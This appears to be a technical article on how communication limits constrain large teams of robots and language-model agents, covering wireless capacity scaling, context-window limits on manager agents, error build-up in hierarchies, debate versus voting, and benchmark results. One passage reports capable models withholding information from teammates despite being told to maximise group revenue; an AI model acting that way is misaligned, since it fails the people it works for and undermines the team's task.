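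The law follows from how much space and how many transmissions a message uses. Let D be the width of the area and r the length of one hop:

1. A transmission over distance r drowns out other signals around its receiver, so it occupies an area proportional to r². The network can fit about D²/r² transmissions at once.
2. A random partner is typically a distance of the order of D away. A message needs about D/r hops to get there, and each hop is a separate transmission.
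3. Dividing the number of simultaneous transmissions by the number each message needs gives a total throughput proportional to D/r. Shorter hops are therefore better, even though they require more relaying.
4. A hop must at least reach the nearest neighbour, which is about D/√n away. With hops of that length, total throughput is proportional to √n.

Each agent's share is the total divided by n, and falls as 1/√n.

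For example, if one robot in ten can transmit at any moment, at 1 megabit a second, a ten-by-ten grid of 100 robots can have ten simultaneous transmissions. If a typical message needs ten hops, the network delivers 1 megabit a second in total, or 10 kilobits per robot. In a hundred-by-hundred grid of 10,000 robots, 1,000 can transmit at once but a typical message needs 100 hops, so the network delivers 10 megabits a second, or 1 kilobit per robot. Increasing the number of robots a hundredfold therefore raises total capacity tenfold and cuts each robot's share to a tenth.

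This is still better than a single channel on which everyone is in range, where the share would fall a hundredfold. The slower decline also makes the maximum team size more sensitive to how much each robot sends. In the example, a robot's share is 100/√n kilobits a second, so if every robot needs 8 kilobits a second, as in the opening calculation, the team can have 156 members. Cutting that rate to a tenth, or 0.8 kilobits a second, would allow a team a hundred times as large, with about 15,600 members.

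Premise 3 therefore still holds with spatial reuse, provided that agents keep sending to random, distant partners, which few robot teams do. If every robot needs the state of every other, the situation is worse than under the law, because each robot's own receiver becomes the bottleneck. At 8 kilobits a second per teammate, a receiver that takes in 1 megabit a second can follow at most 125 teammates, regardless of the size of the area or how messages are routed. The situation is much better if robots need only their neighbours' states.

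### Transmitting together

The square-root law also depends on treating other signals as noise. Özgür, Lévêque and Tse dropped that assumption and found a scheme whose total throughput grows almost in proportion to the number of radios. It uses MIMO (multiple-input multiple-output), in which several antennas transmit different data at the same time and several receiving antennas jointly separate the mixture. The antennas at each end usually belong to one device, but in this scheme they belong to a group of separate radios working together.

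Suppose a robot in a cluster of 50 has 50 bits to send across the network. It gives one bit to each robot in the cluster. The whole cluster then transmits at once, and each robot in the destination's cluster receives a different mixture of the 50 signals. These robots pass what they received to the destination, which works out the original bits. The long-distance step carries 50 bits in the time one bit would have taken.

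The local exchanges before and after that step use up capacity, and this is where the hierarchy comes in. The clusters can handle their own exchanges in the same way, using smaller clusters inside them. Özgür and colleagues prove that if a scheme has a total throughput of n^b, adding a level of cooperation raises it to n^(1/(2−b)). Starting from radios that simply take turns, for which b = 0, the exponent rises as follows:

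| Levels of cooperation | Total throughput grows as | Fall in each agent's share from 100 to 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | constant | 100-fold |
| 1 | n^(1/2) | 10-fold |
| 2 | n^(2/3) | 4.6-fold |
| 3 | n^(3/4) | 3.2-fold |
| 9 | n^(9/10) | 1.6-fold |

With one level, throughput grows only as fast as the square-root law, and it takes at least two levels to do better. The throughput formula also contains a constant that depends on the chosen exponent, so the table shows growth rates but does not show which scheme is faster for a given team.

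The near-linear result applies when radios are added to a fixed area. If the area grows with the team, the power that reaches a distant cluster also matters. In open space, where signal power falls with the square of distance, growth can still be nearly linear. If power falls with the cube of distance or faster, as it may among obstacles, growth is no faster than √n even with cooperation.

The physics of radio waves also limits capacity. Lee and Chung (2010), in *Capacity Scaling of Wireless Ad Hoc Networks*, note that a signal's phase, its position in the wave's cycle, depends on distance, so signals from neighbouring radios are related and receivers cannot always separate them. Özgür and colleagues had assumed that each signal arrives with an independent random phase. Franceschetti and colleagues had shown from Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, that the number of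 separate signals a network can carry is limited to roughly its width divided by the wavelength. Lee and Chung proved that capacity grows as the smaller of this limit and the number of radios, apart from an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent.

In their example, 100 radios occupy a square 100 metres across and transmit at 300 MHz, a wavelength of 1 metre. The limit is about 100 signals, which does not restrict the network. With 10,000 radios on a square 1 kilometre across, the limit is about 1,000 signals, a tenth of what linear growth would need. Increasing the frequency to 3 GHz shortens the wavelength to 10 centimetres and raises the limit to about 10,000. If the frequency stays fixed while team and area grow in proportion, the limit grows only with √n. Cooperation may still give a higher total than relaying, but each agent's share shrinks again.

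This kind of cooperation would be hard for moving robots. The scheme of Özgür and colleagues requires every radio to know the current strength and phase of the signal paths, and phases change substantially when a radio moves about a wavelength. At Wi-Fi's 2.4 GHz the wavelength is 12.5 centimetres, which a drone flying at 5 metres a second covers in 25 milliseconds. Their result shows that interference alone does not impose the square-root law, but a robot team planning its traffic today would still do better to rely on relaying.

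### Carrying messages by robot

Robots can also move data by driving it to its destination. Grossglauser and Tse showed that when radios move at random, each can keep a constant share of capacity as the network grows, by handing its message to a passing radio that later comes close to the recipient. But the average delay grows with the size of the network. In *Robotic Message Ferrying for Wireless Networks using Coarse-Grained Backpressure Control*, Wang, Gasparri and Krishnamachari (2013) later asked what changes if a scheduler decides where the robots go.

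In one model, robots carry data between fixed pairs of senders and receivers. A single robot serving a pair spends half its time at each end, so it provides half the speed of a direct radio link at close range. Two robots working in alternation provide the full speed, so a network with two robots per pair could carry as much as if every sender stood next to its receiver, apart from the time lost to travel. Each pair's capacity stays constant as long as the number of robots grows in proportion to the number of pairs. Total capacity then grows in proportion to the number of agents, which contradicts premise 3.

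The delay no longer depends on the size of the team, but it can still be long. Suppose the points are at most 1 kilometre apart and the robots travel at 10 metres a second, so that a trip takes up to 100 seconds. If the scheduler assigns new destinations every 1,000 seconds, travel takes up at most 10% of the capacity and a message may take up to 33 minutes. Reassigning every 200 seconds shortens the longest delay to under 7 minutes but may take up half the capacity. Delays of several minutes could be acceptable for photographs and maps, but two drones on a collision course need an answer sooner. The carriers may also have little time left for the team's actual task. Wang and colleagues tested their scheduling method by analysis and simulation, not on physical robots.

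### When robots only need their neighbours

The square-root law no longer applies when messages do not have to travel far. Lee and Chung note that if every radio communicates with its nearest neighbour, total throughput can grow in proportion to n at any wavelength. No message needs relaying, and each new pair uses only a small part of the area.

Weber, Andrews and Jindal (2010), in *An overview of the transmission capacity of wireless networks*, measure this kind of traffic by the number of successful transmissions per unit of area. Their radios transmit at random moments without coordinating, each to a receiver at distance r. If at most a small fraction ε of transmissions may fail, the density of successful ones cannot be much higher than

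ε / (π × r² × s^(2/α))

Here s is how many times stronger than the combined interference a signal must be, and signal power falls with distance as 1/distance^α. The number of robots does not appear in the formula. A team can grow without limit if the area grows with it, but crowding more robots into the same area raises the failure rate. Halving r allows four times as many transmissions in the same area.

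The formula also gives a much lower limit than the opening calculation. Suppose robots must reach 10 metres with a failure rate of 10%, reception requires a signal ten times stronger than the interference, and α = 4. The exact formula then gives about 91 successful transmissions per square kilometre at any moment. A robot that sends 800 bits ten times a second on a 1-megabit channel transmits 0.8% of the time, so a square kilometre can hold about 12,600 such robots. That puts only four within 10 metres of a given robot, compared with the 125 that fit if transmissions never overlap and no interference arrives from outside the range. Rules for taking turns can recover part of the difference. Doubling the number of robots in the same area would raise the failure rate to about 20%.

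*Distributed Spatial Awareness for Robot Swarms* (Jones and Hauert, 2024) reports the same dependence on density in a simulation of robots that have no satellite positioning and must agree on a common map grid. Each robot estimates its own movement, notes the relative positions of robots within half a metre, and exchanges estimates with one robot in that range ten times a second. In an arena of 25 square metres, bandwidth per robot rose strongly with density, because each robot more often had another robot in range and had more shared observations to exchange. Each robot still needed only a few hundred bytes a second. At 500 bytes a second each, a 1-megabit-per-second channel would have room for 250 robots all in range of one another, leaving out headers.

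When Jones and Hauert enlarged the team and the arena together, keeping the density constant, the robots took longer to agree on the grid. Every robot has to influence every other, and over a larger area that influence must pass through more encounters. Communicating only locally can therefore keep the channel clear, but a larger team will still take longer to reach a shared result.

Robots can also send information across a large area through local exchanges if they merge it on the way. Kobayashi, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Algorithm with Emergent Area Partitioning and Base Station's Situation Awareness*, simulated patrols over a field of 400 squares, each 30 metres wide, with teams of 5, 10 or 15 agents including a fixed base station. Each robot keeps a list of how long ago each square was last visited, and when two robots come within 180 metres, they copy each other's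 more recent entries. The list stays the same length however many robots contribute to it. Some robots came to patrol the far squares, while others stayed nearer the base and relayed the distant robots' updates to it.

The researchers then limited each exchange to the 8 most recently updated of the 400 entries. The intervals between visits hardly changed for the smaller teams. With 15 agents, the intervals grew by less than 10%, and the base station's information was on average 15% older. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the larger team was affected more because robots in a denser team need more communication to avoid heading for the same square.

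The small loss makes sense because new information arises slowly in this task. A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second takes about 20 seconds to reach the next square, so 14 patrolling robots together make fewer than one new visit a second. Eight entries a second are enough to keep robots up to date if they are in regular contact. The cap matters mainly when two robots meet after a long separation and have more than eight updates to pass on.

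## How many messages one agent can read

A team of language models is usually limited by how much an agent can read, rather than how much it can send. A 2,000-token report is about 1,500 words, or roughly 10 kilobytes of text, which an ordinary internet connection delivers in a fraction of a second. Every new agent brings its own context window, but an agent that must read everybody's reports still has only one. Premise 3, that capacity grows more slowly than traffic, therefore holds for that agent but not for the team as a whole.

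*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) works out the consequences for teams in which many agents work on the same question and managers read and combine their messages. Besides the context window W and the message length m, the theory uses two quantities. The fidelity γ is the share of a message's signal that survives when one agent writes it in m tokens and another reads it, so it rises with m. The correlation ρ measures how often agents make the same mistakes. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and close to 1 if they nearly always fail together.

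### One reader or a tree of readers

In a star, a single manager reads one message from each of N agents. The messages take up N × m tokens, which must fit in the window, so

N ≤ W/m

With W = 128,000 and m = 2,000, the manager can read reports from 64 agents. Reports of 500 tokens would raise the limit to 256, and reports of 8,000 tokens would lower it to 16. A larger budget does not raise the limit. If someone paid for a thousand agents, the manager would have no room for 936 of their 2,000-token reports.

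A tree gets around this by adding managers. Each manager reads at most b messages (its fan-in) and writes one message of length m to the manager above. Since 64 messages would fill the window, leaving no space for instructions or an answer, we use b = 63, which also rules out tied votes. If 63 managers each read messages from 63 agents, and a top manager reads the managers' messages, the team has 63 × 63 = 3,969 working agents and no window overflows. A third layer of managers would raise the number to 250,047.

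The extra layer adds few tokens. If every message counts once when written and once when read, the star uses 4,000 tokens per working agent on communication and the two-layer tree uses about 4,060. But the tree loses information, because each manager condenses 126,000 tokens of reports into 2,000. Liu and colleagues prove that with an unlimited window, no other topology could beat the star. A manager who sees every message can do anything with them that a tree could, and can also use details the tree would have dropped. A tree is therefore worth using only when the reports do not all fit in one agent's window.

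### The price of each layer

To put a number on the loss, Liu and colleagues first consider agents that estimate a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the chance that a repair will work. They measure accuracy by the mean squared error, v. Each message adds a random distortion with variance σ², which shrinks as messages get longer. (This σ has nothing to do with the σ in normalised bandwidth.) A manager averages the b estimates it receives, and its own error is

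v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/b) + σ²/b

Averaging cancels the part of the errors that is independent and leaves the shared part. It also averages out the distortion, but every layer adds some more. As the layers increase, the error approaches a floor that more agents cannot lower:

σ² / ((b − 1)(1 − ρ))

Suppose each working agent has a squared error of 0.04, so that it typically misses by 0.2, and messages typically distort an estimate by 0.1, so that σ² = 0.01. With a fan-in of 5 and ρ = 0.2, each layer multiplies the error by 0.36 and adds 0.002:

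| Layers of managers | Working agents | Squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0400 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.0164 | 0.128 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.0079 | 0.089 |
| 3 | 125 | 0.0048 | 0.070 |
| 4 | 625 | 0.0037 | 0.061 |
| No limit | No limit | 0.0031 | 0.056 |

The last 500 agents reduce the typical error by only 0.009. Longer messages that halved σ² would help more, because they would halve the floor on squared error. A tree can even increase the error if agents start below that floor. For example, if each agent started with a squared error of 0.002, the first layer would raise it to 0.0027.

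These figures are also too optimistic for many real teams, because they use the same ρ at every layer. When copies of one model share a misconception, it survives in every manager's average, so the managers' errors are more correlated than the agents' errors. If every pair of working agents in the example has ρ = 0.2, even across branches, the squared error settles at 0.0105 instead of 0.0031. A star with an unlimited window would settle at 0.008. The 0.0031 figure is realistic only if the branches make different systematic errors, for instance because they run different models.

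In a chain, each agent reads one message and passes on its own version, so no context window fills up. But if the agents only relay messages, their distortions add up, and the squared error after L handoffs is v + Lσ². In the example, four handoffs double it from 0.04 to 0.08. If the first agent gives the right yes-or-no answer 90% of the time and each handoff has a 10% chance of reversing it, the answer is right only 63% of the time after five handoffs. A chain makes sense when each agent contributes something new, such as a test result. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports that, with four agents, a chain accumulated 1.77 times as much error as a star. The paper's formula gives a factor of 2 when the agents' errors are independent and 1 when they are identical.

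### When a majority vote fades to chance

Votes behave differently from averages. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 52% of the time. At least two of them will be right 53% of the time, so the majority has an edge of 3 percentage points over chance, compared with 2 for a single agent. A majority of three multiplies any small edge by about 1.5.

The manager will sometimes take a yes for a no, because the report was unclear or too short. If a share f of the messages arrives reversed, the edge shrinks by the factor γ = 1 − 2f before the manager counts the votes. With one message in ten reversed, an edge of 2 points shrinks to 1.6 and the vote raises it to 2.4. With one in five reversed, it shrinks to 1.2 and the vote raises it only to 1.8. The two effects cancel when

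1.5 × (1 − 2f) = 1

which gives f = 1/6. If fewer than one message in six arrives reversed, a weak signal grows from layer to layer until it levels off, at 94% accuracy if the share is one in ten. At one in six or more, the signal fades towards 50%, and adding layers makes the team worse. Liu and colleagues prove that this threshold decides the outcome for any starting accuracy above chance, however high.

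To include correlated errors, they assume that with probability ρ all b votes in a group are identical, in which case a majority is no better than a single vote. Otherwise the votes are independent. If F is the factor by which a majority of b independent votes multiplies a small edge, the gain per layer becomes

γ × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × F)

and the signal survives a deep tree only if the gain exceeds 1. F grows roughly with the square root of the fan-in, so a manager who can read more messages tolerates more errors in them:

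| Fan-in b | Factor F | Reversed messages tolerated, independent errors | The same at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 1.88 | 23.3% | 15.2% |
| 11 | 2.71 | 31.5% | 23.0% |
| 63 | 6.36 | 42.1% | 36.4% |

A team with a higher fan-in also needs fewer layers. If independent agents are right 52% of the time and one message in ten is reversed, two layers of fan-in 63 raise accuracy to about 60% after the first layer and 90% after the second. Eight layers of fan-in 3 reach only 58.5%, even though they use more agents (6,561 instead of 3,969). The size of the window therefore affects how well a large team decides as well as how many agents it can include. But shortening messages to fit more agents under each manager can reduce accuracy if the shorter messages are misread more often.

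Like the formula for averages, the formula for votes is too optimistic. With perfect messages, it predicts that a deep enough tree is always right, even at ρ = 0.9, because it assumes that errors are correlated within each group of votes but independent between groups. A misconception shared by all the agents would pass through the whole tree.

Liu and colleagues tested the threshold in a synthetic simulation with a fan-in of 5, one message in five reversed and a starting accuracy of 52.5%. The formula puts the boundary at ρ ≈ 0.24. The simulated votes closely matched the predictions on both sides of it, and the transition was sharper with 30 layers than with 10. But the simulation drew its votes from the theory's own assumptions, so it checks the mathematics and provides no evidence about language models. A hierarchy with ten layers and a fan-in of 5 would also need 9.8 million agents. In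 a real hierarchy with two or three layers, a gain slightly below 1 would cause a small loss of accuracy that would be hard to distinguish from losses with other causes.

The cited evidence about real teams comes from experiments by Kim and colleagues, in which crowded context windows and shared mistakes also held teams back. The agreement is only qualitative, because nobody measured γ and ρ for those teams and used them to predict the results. Researchers could estimate γ by asking one agent to express a known yes or no in m tokens and counting how often another agent reads it correctly. They could estimate ρ by giving several agents the same questions and checking how often the agents fail together.

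### Many agents or one stronger agent

A tree that amplifies the signal can still be a poor use of the budget, since the same tokens could let one agent think for longer. Liu and colleagues compare the two by their growth rates. As long as the edge is small, a tree's edge grows in proportion to N^s, where

s = log(gain per layer) / log b

They call s the organisation exponent. A single agent's edge grows as its compute to the power κ, the single-agent exponent (their β). The team can outgrow the single agent only if s > κ.

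When one message in ten is reversed and errors are independent, s is 0.39 for a wide tree with a fan-in of 63 and 0.17 for a narrow tree with a fan-in of 3. Suppose κ = 0.2, so that a hundred times the compute multiplies a single agent's edge by 2.5. Using a hundred times as many agents instead would multiply the edge by 6.1 in the wide tree and 2.1 in the narrow one, so only the wide tree beats the single agent. Correlated errors reduce this advantage, and at ρ = 0.5 the wide tree's factor falls to 3.3.

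The theory also gives the best way to divide the budget in such a tree. Each working agent should use κ/(s − κ) times as many tokens for its own work as for its share of the communication. For the wide tree with 2,000-token messages, that is about 4,200 tokens per agent if κ = 0.2 and 33,000 if κ = 0.35. As κ approaches s, the best team has fewer and stronger agents, and once κ reaches s, one agent should get the whole budget. For a fixed fan-in, the best message length never falls as the budget rises, so a team with a larger budget should compress its reports less.

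No tree of majority votes can have an s above 1/2, because F is never larger than the square root of b. Quadrupling the number of agents can therefore at most double the edge. On a task where κ is 1/2 or more, one agent with the whole budget improves at least as fast as any such tree. In practice, the comparison also stops applying early, because little edge remains to gain once accuracy is high. The wide tree in the earlier example reaches that point in two layers, going from 52% to 90%, and agents that start at 90% are already at that point.

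### Reading takes room from reasoning

Liu and colleagues assume that an agent reasons equally well however much it has to read. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, drop this assumption. They study debates of the kind Ferreira and colleagues ran, in which reading and reasoning share one window. The room left for reasoning is

g = W − q − c − (n − 1) × m

where q is the length of the question, c a small fixed overhead and n the number of agents. Each added agent takes m tokens of reasoning from every other agent.

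Accuracy drops sharply once g is less than the length a model needs to work through a problem, because the answer is then missing or unfinished. On school arithmetic problems of about 128 tokens, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reaches half its best accuracy with 256 tokens of reasoning. Suppose the window is 2,000 tokens, the overhead 64 and each message 320. With five agents, each has 528 tokens left for reasoning and, by the fitted curve, is right 87% of the time, the same as with unlimited room. Adding a sixth agent cuts the room to 208 tokens and each agent's accuracy to 17%, and voting then amplifies wrong answers.

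The theory therefore predicts a best group size, which balances each agent's margin (the chance of the right answer minus the chance of the most common wrong one) against the benefit of more votes. The best size rises with the window, but by at most one agent for every m tokens, and it falls as ρ rises. If the window is so large that reading no longer cuts into reasoning, there is no best size, and each added agent helps slightly less than the one before.

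Nguyen and colleagues can calculate the best team size without running a debate. They measure how one agent's accuracy depends on the length of its reasoning and estimate ρ from answers the agents give before reading one another's. They tested the method on five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, four sets of questions, windows of 1,200 to 6,500 tokens and up to eight agents. On average, the sizes it chose scored 1.4 percentage points below the best size. Always using one agent scored 4.1 points below the best, and always using the largest group scored 26.8 points below. When they replaced their S-shaped accuracy curve with the power law that Liu and colleagues use, the average gap rose only slightly, to just under 2 points, although the power law fitted the single-agent data much worse. Accounting for the tokens used for reading seems to matter more here than the exact shape of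 the curve.

They also compared debate with a plain vote among agents that never read each other's answers. The vote matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 combinations of model, task, window and group size. It was significantly better in 57%, and debate was significantly better in 0.5%. The gap at the smallest window was 42 points, but that includes groups so large that the researchers had to guarantee each agent a minimum of 64 tokens. Without those groups, the gap was 13.7 points. On the arithmetic problems with the Qwen model, it was below one point at 6,000 tokens and stayed within chance variation up to 32,000.

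Even with ample room, reading another agent's answer had little effect on accuracy. With reasoning fixed at 2,048 tokens, it raised the Falcon model's accuracy by 2.3 and 4.1 points on two tasks and lowered Qwen's by 2.0 and 3.8. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research that reached a similar conclusion, that most of the gains from debate come from the vote and little from the exchange of messages.

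The models in these tests typically reason for only a few hundred tokens. Models that write thousands of tokens before answering would fill even much larger context windows, as happened in the debates run by Ferreira and colleagues.

### How much another vote adds

Nguyen and colleagues measured ρ between copies of the same model and found values from 0.34 to 0.80, depending on the model and the task. The values changed little with the window or the size of the group. A group of n agents is worth about as much as

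n / (1 + ρ × (n − 1))

independent votes, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, the 64 agents of a full star are worth 1.97 independent votes, and the 3,969 agents of the two-layer tree are worth 2.00. If all the agents answer the same question from the same information, then, removing the reading limit would gain almost nothing. Few of these votes are worth reading in the first place.

Using different models helps less than one might expect, because their errors are often correlated. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), models from three developers judged how forecasting questions had turned out, and their errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69. The Llama model was wrong in 77% of the cases where the DeepSeek model was wrong. Stronger models may not help either, since *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of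 Small Language Models* cites evidence that the errors of more capable models are more correlated. The chain and star in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* are an exception, with a low error correlation. By the paper's formula, their error ratio of 1.77 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09, although the paper gives an upper bound of 0.06.

The star limit can actually cap a team's size when its agents hold different information. If 64 agents have each read a different part of an archive, their reports can't be treated as votes on one question, and their manager may need to read every one.

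### What larger windows change

Context windows have grown well beyond the example's 128,000 tokens. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*, GPT-5.2 could take in 400,000 tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists one of 1 million. Smaller windows remain in use. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists sizes of 200,000, 500,000 and 1 million tokens, depending on the model.

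GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 922,000 tokens of input, enough for 461 reports of 2,000 tokens each. Few teams have that many agents reporting to one manager. The model can also write up to 128,000 tokens, and its context window is exactly large enough for both, so filling the input does not reduce how much it can write. The collapse that Nguyen and colleagues describe should therefore not occur within a single answer from this model. It can still occur under a tight token budget, where every message an agent reads uses tokens it could have spent on reasoning.

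Reading so much is expensive, however. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and doubles the rate for prompts above 272,000 tokens. A manager can read 136 reports for $2.72, but reading 461 costs $18.44, nearly seven times as much for 3.4 times as many reports. If all 461 agents read one another's reports, a single round would cost about $8,500. Caching lowers the price of rereading unchanged text, though cached text takes up as much of the context window as new text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists new input at $8 per million tokens and cached input at $0.20.

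A model may also use a long input less well than a short one. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out that an earlier proof that a single agent is superior to a team assumes "perfect context utilization", meaning that the agent extracts as much from a long context as from a short one. The proof that a star beats every tree when windows are unlimited similarly assumes that the manager makes the best possible use of everything it reads. If attention to each report declines as reports accumulate, seven managers with 66 reports each could do better than one manager with 461, even though all the reports would fit in one window. They would do better only if their summaries lost less information than the single manager overlooked.

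### Reading selectively and asking again

A manager can oversee more agents if it reads a headline from each one and only some of the reports in full. Suppose each of 1,000 agents sends a 100-token headline along with its 2,000-token report. The headlines take up 100,000 tokens, which leaves room in a 128,000-token window for 14 full reports. The manager can oversee 1,000 agents this way, compared with 64 if it read every report in full. It can also ask follow-up questions, which use few tokens when one short question identifies the missing fact, as in the lookup problem.

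Selective reading works only if the headlines show which reports matter. An agent that has seen half of a fault may not know that its observation is important until someone combines it with another agent's. If the answer depends on a detail in every report, as an exact count of distinct items does, reading only some of the reports gives the wrong answer. Follow-up questions also take time, and the questions and replies take up space in the context window.

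Software for engineering simulations limits what an agent reads in several ways. *MarkovSim* describes an agent for structural analysis that sees only its three best earlier attempts and one failure. Another system, for simulating fluid flow, splits the work into stages, keeps recent errors word for word and summarizes older lessons. Without such limits, one model lost track of its constraints as repeated trial and error filled its context window, and could change the simulation's parameters arbitrarily.

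A manager can also read in batches. It reads 63 reports, writes a 2,000-token summary, clears its window and continues with the summary and the next 62 reports. In 64 batches, one manager can read the same 3,969 reports as the two-layer tree. The context window therefore limits how much an agent can take into account at once, but the agent can read any amount given enough time. Reading in batches takes longer than using parallel managers, though. It also turns the star into a chain, because the manager rewrites the content of the first reports in 63 later summaries. In the tree, each report's content passes through only two managers.

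### Messages that carry more than a vote

The threshold of one message in six applies to messages that convey a single yes or no. Real reports can contain reasons, measurements or code, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that richer messages could exceed the theory's limits, including the cap of 1/2 on s. In their terms, a clearer report format raises γ and independent checking lowers ρ, though both usually require extra tokens. Fidelity, γ, falls whenever a message fails, whether the sender leaves out half of a table or the reader misuses a table it received in full.

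Reports help most when the manager can check them. If ten agents independently look for a bug and each has a 20% chance of finding it, at least one finds it 89% of the time. A majority vote would almost always miss it, but a single agent can convince the manager by sending a failing test with its claim. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* discusses a model in which the manager picks the correct answer with probability r whenever some agent has it. With r = 0.9, the team of ten succeeds 80% of the time.

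According to the paper, the model's comparison is unfair because the budgets are unequal: the team makes ten calls for every one the single agent makes. If one agent made ten independent attempts and tested each result, it would have the same 89% chance of finding the bug without needing any reports. The team would still finish sooner, since its ten attempts run at the same time.

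## Language-model teams measured from two to a hundred agents

Language-model teams often score lower as they grow, but a falling score does not show that they ran out of bandwidth. Suppose five agents each hold one region's sales figures and the team must report the national total. The answer can be wrong for several reasons:

| What goes wrong | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing messages | One agent never sends its region's figure | More or fuller messages |
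| Failed integration | All five figures arrive, but the agent adding them makes a mistake | Better reasoning by the reader |
| Shared errors | Every agent misreads the same column heading | Different models or an outside check |
| Less compute per agent | The team splits one agent's token budget, and each agent cuts its work short | A larger budget or fewer agents |

A team is bandwidth-limited if its score would rise if the agents could send, carry or read more. It is integration-limited if the agents have received the facts they need but fail to turn them into the right answer. Extra capacity does not help an integration-limited team and may harm it by giving the agents more to read.

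Teams sometimes fail to share information even when they have the capacity to do so. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes an experiment in which agents could help one another without losing anything themselves and were told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, and the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The researchers automated one side of the communication and found that several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing helped those models, and explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked competence.

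### Thirty tasks with divided data

*Silo-Bench* divided the data for 30 tasks equally among 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents. Ten tasks need one short summary from each agent, such as finding the largest number. Ten mostly need data from neighbours, such as computing a running total, and ten can need data from any agent, such as sorting. In each run, the agents communicated in one of three ways: messages to named teammates, broadcasts or shared files. The agents decided what to share, with whom and when. Three models were tested, with one run for each combination of task, team size, communication method and model, or 1,620 runs in total.

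DeepSeek-V3.1 had an average success rate of 36.9%, compared with 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B. No way of communicating was best for all three. DeepSeek did best with broadcasts (40.4%) and worst with shared files (31.5%), while the other two did best with addressed messages. The following table shows DeepSeek's results by team size:

| Agents | Summary tasks | Neighbour tasks | Tasks needing data from anyone | Messages per ordered pair | Messages sent per agent |
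|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.0% | 61.7% | 36.2% | 2.80 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 72.0% | 55.3% | 17.2% | 1.94 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 68.7% | 28.3% | 10.0% | 1.19 | 10.7 |
| 20 | 65.7% | 29.5% | 5.7% | 0.72 | 13.7 |
| 50 | 38.1% | 17.4% | 0% | 0.25 | 12.3 |
| 100 | 40.6% | 14.3% | 0% | 0.14 | 13.9 |

Messages per pair, which the researchers call communication density, fell to a twentieth of the initial value, but the number of ordered pairs grew from 2 to 9,900. Each agent sent more messages as teams grew to 20 agents, and about the same number after that.

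Whether 14 messages per agent are enough depends on the task. To find the largest number held by any of 100 agents, 99 can report to one, which then sends each of them the answer, for 198 messages in total. DeepSeek's teams of 100 sent about 1,390 on average, seven times as many. If every agent needed data directly from every other agent, the team would have to send at least 9,900.

The agents also had room to read more. Each had a context window of 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek's agents used 7.5% of it on average and 76.9% at most, while agents running on the other two models used less than 3% on average. DeepSeek's agents also wrote about 80% more each in teams of 100 than in pairs.

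### The same data in one agent's hands

The tasks themselves grew with the teams. Each agent's share of the data stayed the same size, so a team of 100 had 50 times as much data as a pair. The researchers therefore also gave all the data to a single agent. These are the results for GPT-OSS:

| Data for this many agents | Summary tasks: one agent | Summary tasks: team | Data from anyone: one agent | Data from anyone: team |
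|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 0% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

Much of the decline therefore occurred without any communication. At the largest size, the data averaged about 31,000 tokens, a quarter of the single agent's context window, and the agent still failed on 80% of the summary tasks. If the members of a 100-agent team shared all their raw data without error, each would face the same long calculation. A team can avoid this by having each agent summarise its own share first, but GPT-OSS's teams did only half as well as the single agent.

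The exact loss from teamwork is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. Its comparison with a single agent gives GPT-OSS pairs an average of 61.7% across all three types of task, but its summary of results by team size gives 34.4% for the same pairs. For teams of 100, the two figures are close, at 5.0% and 6.4%, and both sets of figures show a steep decline.

### Same messages, different arithmetic

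Two of the summary tasks provide the clearest evidence against a shortage of bandwidth. In one, the team counts how many numbers fall within a given range. In the other, it computes a checksum of all the data. Both tasks require one number from each agent, and both answers are likely to be wrong if a report is missing. DeepSeek averaged 71% on the count and 6% on the checksum. Traffic does not explain this gap, since the counts only need adding up, while the checksum requires the parity calculation described earlier for every binary digit.

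The researchers also classified 301 runs, of which 153 succeeded. In 112 runs, agents submitted answers before they had enough information. One agent had heard from only 28 of 100 agents. In 90 runs the agents gave conflicting answers, and in 86 an agent had received all the data but computed the wrong result. Many runs had more than one of these problems.

Agents that answered early were missing messages, but they could have waited, since a run could last 100 rounds and failed runs took 12.7 on average. Adding a planning round before agents exchanged data raised DeepSeek's score with addressed messages from 39.9% to 47.2% on neighbour tasks and from 11.5% to 17.8% on tasks needing data from any agent. The channel's capacity did not change, so these gains came from better organisation.

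The researchers take the gap between full and partial correctness as further evidence of failed integration. On summary tasks, DeepSeek scored 62% for exact answers and 88% when near misses also counted. On tasks where an agent might need data from any other agent, teams of 50 or more had partial scores of 8 to 16% and never fully succeeded.

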